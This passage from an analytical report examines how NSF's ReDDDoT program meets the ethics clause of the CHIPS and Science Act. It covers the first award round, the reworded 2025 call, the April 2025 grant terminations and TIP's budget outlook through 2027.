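Oddly, NSF did not use this argument with applicants. In its webinar on the call, NSF quoted Section 10398 in full and a different passage of Section 10383, about partnerships among universities, nonprofits, labor organizations and businesses. The call itself echoes that passage but not the one on ethical consequences.

### How much of the clause ReDDDoT covers

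Congress applied Section 10398 to how challenges and technologies are chosen, how awards are made, and how projects are conducted. ReDDDoT contributes most to the last of these. It expected teams to consider ethics throughout a technology's life, which is close to what Congress asked for. Experts on the social side of technology also helped run the program, since two of the eight program officers named in the call came from the social science directorate.

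The program also fits well with Representative Haley Stevens's account of what Congress intended. Stevens wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the Act's ethics provisions "were designed to empower scientists and engineers" to consider the implications of their research throughout its lifecycle. The program pays willing researchers to do this.

Perhaps the best argument for ReDDDoT is that TIP could not apply good ethical methods across its portfolio until someone had developed and tested them. If a ReDDDoT team produced a reliable way to audit AI systems, TIP could require it in other programs. But the call included no step for doing this. NSF asked grantees to share their results with relevant disciplines and sectors, and did not commit TIP to using them.

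The first argument against the call's fit with the law is the program's size. The planned $16 million was less than 3% of TIP's budget for 2024, and some of it came from the foundations and other directorates. Section 10398 also covers TIP's other spending, but the ReDDDoT call changed nothing for a company or university applying to another TIP program. ReDDDoT also drew applicants who already wanted to work on responsible technology. A research team with no interest in the subject could apply elsewhere, and its project might need the scrutiny more.

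The program did even less for the selection of technologies. Applicants had to work within the list that Congress had written, and NSF offered to use workshop results to set ReDDDoT's own priorities, not TIP's. Yet the clause seems to have been meant originally for this selection. An earlier House bill, quoted by ASTC, an association of science centers and museums, would have had NSF seek public input so that ethical considerations were "explicitly integrated into the priorities for the Directorate". Congress later softened "explicitly integrated" to "taken into account" and extended the clause to awards and projects, which is the part that ReDDDoT mainly serves.

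### What else TIP did

Before ReDDDoT existed, NSF formally asked the public how TIP should set its priorities. The request was open from April to July 2023 and received more than 200 responses, according to NSF's *TIP Roadmap RFI Responses*. NSF asked for evidence on American competitiveness, the kinds of research best suited to TIP, the need for workers, and the technologies that deserved priority because of their effects on the five national challenges. None of the questions mentioned ethics or law, but the last invited comments on any other relevant topic, and some respondents raised those subjects. Andreen Soley of New America drew part of her reply to David Guston from recommendations that PIT-UN scholars had written for this request.

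Their influence is hard to find in the resulting 2024 investment strategy, NSF's *TIP Roadmap*. NSF kept all ten technologies from the Act and put four first: AI, biotechnology, communications, and data and cybersecurity. Disaster prevention, one of ReDDDoT's three priorities, was not among them.

To choose the four, TIP and the nonprofit research organization MITRE assessed each technology against nine "dimensions of competitiveness", including market size, supply chains and national security. Two dimensions, governance and fair access to jobs and training, come close to social concerns. Under governance, however, the analysts looked at the regulations a product must meet before companies can deploy it at scale. They treated regulation as a risk to the technology, and none of the nine dimensions covered risks to the public.

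The roadmap contains some relevant plans. For AI, it listed as a possible investment cross-sector collaborations on building "safety, trust, transparency, and accountability" into AI systems, which is nearly a description of ReDDDoT. For biotechnology, TIP promised to include biosafety and biosecurity requirements in its investments. That is closer to what Congress asked for in Section 10398, because it would apply to projects whose main purpose is to build something. But the main text of the roadmap mentions neither Section 10398 nor ReDDDoT.

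TIP's other new calls would be a better test of compliance. In NSF's *Celebrating the 2nd anniversary of the 'CHIPS and Science Act of 2022'* (2024), Gianchandani and Narcho listed four calls from the past year, on fast wireless networks, protein design, cell-free biochemistry, and privacy-preserving data sharing. The privacy call addresses a social concern directly. For the other three, Gianchandani and Narcho described the technical and economic aims but not how TIP would weigh the ethical implications.

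To protect research from foreign interference, TIP requires applicants to all its programs to disclose their current and pending research support, which shows that it can apply a rule to its whole portfolio. Each Regional Innovation Engine must also name a person responsible for research security. The roadmap has a section on these measures but includes no equivalent measure for ethics, such as a standard question in every call.

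Section 10343, the clause on research ethics across NSF, could supply such a question because it would apply to applicants throughout NSF, including TIP's. NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) was open for responses from 27 August to 15 November. During that period, while NSF was still seeking advice on what to require of other applicants, it announced ReDDDoT's first awards. In a letter to researchers about the request, NSF named ReDDDoT as an existing funding opportunity on ethical and societal risks. The contact for the request, Jason Borenstein, was also one of ReDDDoT's program officers.

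## The first awards and the second call of 2025

NSF announced the first ReDDDoT awards in September 2024, eight months after the launch. It gave more than $18 million to 44 teams. Of these, 21 received planning grants, nine received workshop funding, and 14 received Phase 2 awards for full projects. NSF had also expected to fund two coordination networks, but its list of awards includes none, and the agency did not explain why.

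The 44 awards funded 37 projects, because NSF often gives each institution in a shared project its own award. Four of the 14 Phase 2 awards, at Columbia, Georgetown, the University of Maryland and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, share a title on privacy in AI training data. Three more share a title on digital content, and two share one on language technologies. The other five awards each funded a separate project, for a total of eight Phase 2 projects, the lowest number NSF had planned for. Two of the planning grants also belong to one project, an AI summer institute at New York University and North Central College.

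The total funding is consistent with the lower count of projects. At the call's maximum award sizes, 37 projects would cost about $18.7 million, so most teams probably received close to the maximum. The total exceeded the $16 million NSF had planned. NSF also made about twice as many planning grants as it had expected, so perhaps a third of the money went to teams not yet ready for a full project.

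Of the 37 projects, 20 have AI in their titles, with subjects ranging from open-source models to training for emergency dispatchers. Biotechnology, another priority area, appears in only a few titles and in none of the eight Phase 2 projects. Some planning grants are hard to match to a priority area. One such grant, on alternative systems for human waste, may fit under disaster prevention, which NSF had defined to include environmental sustainability.

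Universities received 38 of the 44 awards, and nonprofits received the other six. No company, local government or tribe received one, although they may be partners in university-led projects. This distribution is consistent with the short deadline favoring established teams, but NSF did not publish a list of unsuccessful applicants for comparison.

### Projects on AI

The four institutions in the privacy project are studying how public interest technology organizations can train AI on personal data without exposing the people in it. The researchers plan to observe such organizations to learn where they face difficult choices, then test ways for the people affected to take part in them. They will also build software to evaluate and explain the resulting AI systems. NSF lists Georgetown's share of the funding as $826,361 for October 2024 through September 2027.

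One of their methods is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation so that the result reveals little about any one person. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a rare disease, and the true number is 40. With the standard method for counts, the noise shifts the number by 1 on average when ε is 1, and by 10 when ε is 0.1. Setting ε to 0.1 protects each patient's privacy much better, but a health department could hardly use the result for planning. Developers of AI models usually add the noise during training and face the same tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. The right ε for a given clinic can't be determined mathematically, so the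 project combines technical work with the question of who should choose it.

In the language project, Indiana University works with Mozilla Common Voice, which collects recordings of volunteers' speech. According to Indiana University's *Dr. Francis Tyers has received a grant from NSF agency* (2024), they planned to create data in under-represented American languages, dialects and accents, mainly for speech recognition. They also wanted the communities to gain the skills to use the data for their own purposes. A planning grant at the University of California, Santa Cruz, addresses a similar problem in speech AI for people who stutter.

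NSF lists no publications or software in Georgetown's record, which is unsurprising because the project has not ended. The workshops had at most a year and should have ended by late 2025. It is unclear whether NSF used their results to set ReDDDoT's priorities, as it had suggested in the call.

### The missing funders

In its award release, NSF named partners "including" the Ford Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Siegel Family Endowment. It left out Pivotal Ventures and the Schmidt fund, which had also backed the launch, and gave no reason. Since "including" suggests a partial list, the omission does not prove that either had withdrawn.

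Pivotal was still working with other funders in July 2024, when the White House announced that Ford, McGovern, Pivotal and Siegel would jointly commit $7 million through 2025 to public interest technology. The Schmidt fund was not part of that commitment, so it is more likely than Pivotal to have withdrawn from ReDDDoT. But it may only have stayed out of a separate project, and NSF still names all five funders on its archived page for the 2024 call.

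The four foundations' commitment included $200,000 for a network at the research institute Data & Society that connects experts with government leaders. Two months later, Data & Society received a ReDDDoT planning grant to study the environmental impacts of AI. This is probably a result of the field's small size rather than favoritism, since the foundations took no part in merit review.

### A smaller second round

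At the July event, the White House also promised at least $16 million from NSF for a second round of ReDDDoT, again with philanthropic partners. This promise came before NSF had announced the first awards. In the same announcement, NSF pledged $32 million for ExLENT, a program of practical training in emerging technologies.

The next call, NSF 25-536, offered $12 million for about 31 awards. NSF posted it on 18 April 2025, with a deadline of 8 July, according to HigherGov's grant listing, *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*. NSF replaced the two phases with three kinds of project: "Execute" for established teams, "Explore" for testing an approach or strengthening a team, and "Inform" for workshops. The expected numbers for 2025 below come from another listing, Grantexec's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) Program*.

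| Kind of project | Expected in 2024 | Funded in 2024 | Expected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, later Explore | 10–12 | 20 | 14–16 |
| Coordination network | 2 | 0 | not offered |
| Workshop, later Inform | 8–10 | 9 | 5–7 |
| Phase 2, later Execute | 8–12 | 8 | 6–8 |
| All projects | 28–36 | 37 | 25–31 |
| Money ($ million) | 16 | more than 18 | 12 |

The new budget was below the pledge by $4 million, the amount the foundations had given to the first round. NSF named no private funder in its synopsis of the new call. The foundations may have dropped out, with NSF paying only its own share, but the matching sums could be a coincidence. NSF had no general objection to such partners, since its 2025 guidance said it was still forming partnerships with philanthropic foundations.

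The 2024 planning grants gave teams up to two years to prepare a larger proposal, but the deadline came less than ten months after NSF announced the grants. A team that used the full two years would have needed a third call to submit its proposal.

### The goals, line by line

NSF kept five goals and rewrote four of them.

| Goal in 2024 | Goal in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stimulate activity and fill gaps in research, innovation and capacity | Accelerate innovation in "use-inspired and translational research" |
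| Create "broad and inclusive" communities of "key stakeholders" | Create "broad" communities of partners from across disciplines and sectors |
| Train the science and engineering workforce in responsible approaches | The same |
| Accelerate social and economic benefits while finding ways to avoid or reduce social and economic harms | Facilitate the benefits while finding ways to avoid or reduce "harms" |
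| Empower communities, including "economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations", to take part in all stages of technology development | Empower "all Americans" to take part in technology development |

The first goal moved the program closer to TIP's main work of turning research into products. The new wording of the last goal still includes poor and marginalized Americans, but it gives reviewers no reason to prefer a project that starts with the people most exposed to harm. Andreen Soley of New America had argued in 2023 that these people should come first.

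NSF also dropped climate change and environmental sustainability from its description of the disaster priority area. Workshops, which in 2024 could address any technology in the CHIPS and Science Act, now had to keep to the three priority areas. The synopsis no longer cited the Act, though NSF kept the Act's phrase "ethical, legal, and societal considerations" in one of the program's two main aims.

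### The terminations of April 2025

On 18 April, NSF also began to cancel grants already under way. Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in the New York Times that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, put the first batch at 402 grants worth $233 million. A week later NSF announced another 701 cancellations, according to Doyle's *National Science Foundation accelerates purge of research grants* (2025). By 21 May it had ended 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). NSF's Director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, who had spoken for ReDDDoT at its launch, resigned before the end of April, according to the grants service Granted AI.

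New grants were in doubt as well. In the week of the ReDDDoT posting, the magazine Science reported that NSF had frozen all new research awards on DOGE's orders, which NSF declined to confirm. If the report was right, NSF was inviting proposals at a time when it could not make new awards.

NSF (2025) explained the terminations in a statement that Panchanathan signed on 18 April and in guidance that it later updated. NSF said that efforts to widen participation in science had to "create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and could not favor some groups over others. It also would not support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe on free speech. It presented the terminations as a way to spend taxpayers' money efficiently, and listed diversity programs, environmental justice and misinformation among the subjects that no longer fit its priorities.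 It refused to hear appeals, arguing that there was nothing to dispute because it was not accusing the researchers of any fault.

The phrase "all Americans" in ReDDDoT's last goal matches this statement, but NSF may have published the goal first. Grantexec dates the call to 8 April, and the University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* lists it from 3 April. The goal and the statement probably both reflect the policy change that began in January. NSF could still have kept some of the old wording, because its new rules allowed projects to widen participation by socioeconomic status if this did not indirectly favor a protected group.

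Scott Delaney, an epidemiologist and former attorney who was tracking the cancellations, objected that Congress requires NSF to study certain subjects in certain ways. A 2010 law, for example, requires the agency to support wider participation in science by women and other underrepresented groups. Other critics suspected that officials had searched for keywords without reading the projects. Eric Wustrow, who lost a grant on internet censorship in China and Iran, asked whether they "just Ctrl+f for certain words", according to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. NSF denied having a list of words to avoid.

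Some of the canceled work was close to ReDDDoT's subjects. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant on AI literacy, a priority of Trump's education department. Other researchers lost grants for helping people detect AI-generated fakes. Portland State University lost almost $1 million from TIP for a program called "Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers". In *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (Zhang, 2025), Andrea Goforth, one of the program's leaders, said that "diverse" partly described the internships and that the recruiting material did not target any group.

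Efficiency is the weakest of NSF's reasons. DOGE did not say how much of the $233 million researchers had already spent, and stopping a study midway can waste the money already spent on it. NSF had a stronger argument when it said that it has always set priorities within the policy of the administration and Congress, but this better justifies refusing new grants than ending existing ones.

In June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to restore some of the grants. In November another ruling left the wider cuts in place while the case continued, according to The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn* (2025). By then NSF had ended nearly 2,000 grants, of which 420 were active again.

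Delaney's legal argument would do little to protect ReDDDoT projects. Since Section 10398 does not call for a grant program, NSF could end a ReDDDoT project without clearly breaking the law's ethics clause.

### The fate of the ReDDDoT grants

It is unclear whether NSF ended any ReDDDoT grants. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, an early count of about 1,040 terminations, includes 46 grants worth $62.2 million from the TIP directorate but does not group them by program.

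NSF lists the Georgetown award as active in its TIP Investment Explorer, a public database that it updates daily from its award records, according to NSF's *User Guide*. TIP called the database "newly launched" at the end of 2025, so the award most likely survived the terminations of that spring. NSF files the award there under "Emerging Technology Pilots" instead of ReDDDoT, which makes the program's other awards harder to trace.

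Other projects also had titles that could have drawn attention. Harvard Medical School held a planning grant for "Cultivating Equity and Ethics in Genetics Innovation". AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* reports that nearly 200 of the grants NSF had ended by late May were Harvard's. The project on digital content at Rochester Institute of Technology, Michigan State and the University of Mississippi may have come close to falling under the new limits on misinformation research. However, a title is poor evidence of what a project does, and none of this shows that NSF canceled either project.

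The public record has also become less complete. NSF has not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025, according to Grant Witness (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the cuts. In April 2026 the government suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, and such suspensions do not appear in public grant records. Berkeley held a one-year ReDDDoT workshop grant on open-source AI, but it had probably ended by then.

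### The program and TIP in late 2026

It is also unclear whether the second call led to any awards. NSF announced the first round about five months after the deadlines, and at that pace it would have announced the second around December 2025. That month TIP's leaders, Gianchandani and Narcho, reviewed the year in a message from NSF (2025) and did not mention ReDDDoT. They did report $38 million for ExLENT, including money from the chipmaker Micron. That total more than covered the other part of the July 2024 pledge.

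TIP had often left ReDDDoT out of such reviews, so the omission does not prove that NSF made no awards. But new awards would have been an obvious thing to include, and NSF had announced the first ones with a press release and a full list. More likely than not, the second round had produced no awards by the end of 2025. There is no clear evidence of awards since, or of a third call.

TIP itself continues, and in their message Gianchandani and Narcho described new ventures such as Tech Labs, a plan to fund independent research organizations that work on technical problems universities and companies struggle to solve. They asked the public to help design it, with comments due in January 2026. This is the kind of formal public input Congress wanted, though Gianchandani and Narcho did not ask specifically about ethics. They also announced that program officers across NSF would have more freedom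 to decide how many outside reviews a proposal needs. This could speed up awards, but it could also leave fewer outsiders in a position to notice an ethical problem.

The administration requested $350 million for TIP in fiscal year 2027, a cut of 43.4% according to Hujber. This implies that TIP had about $618 million in 2026, the same as in the two years before. The plan to close the social science directorate would also remove one of the six directorates behind ReDDDoT. Congress largely rejected similar cuts to science agencies for 2026, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). The Georgetown privacy award will run until 30 September 2027 unless NSF ends it early.
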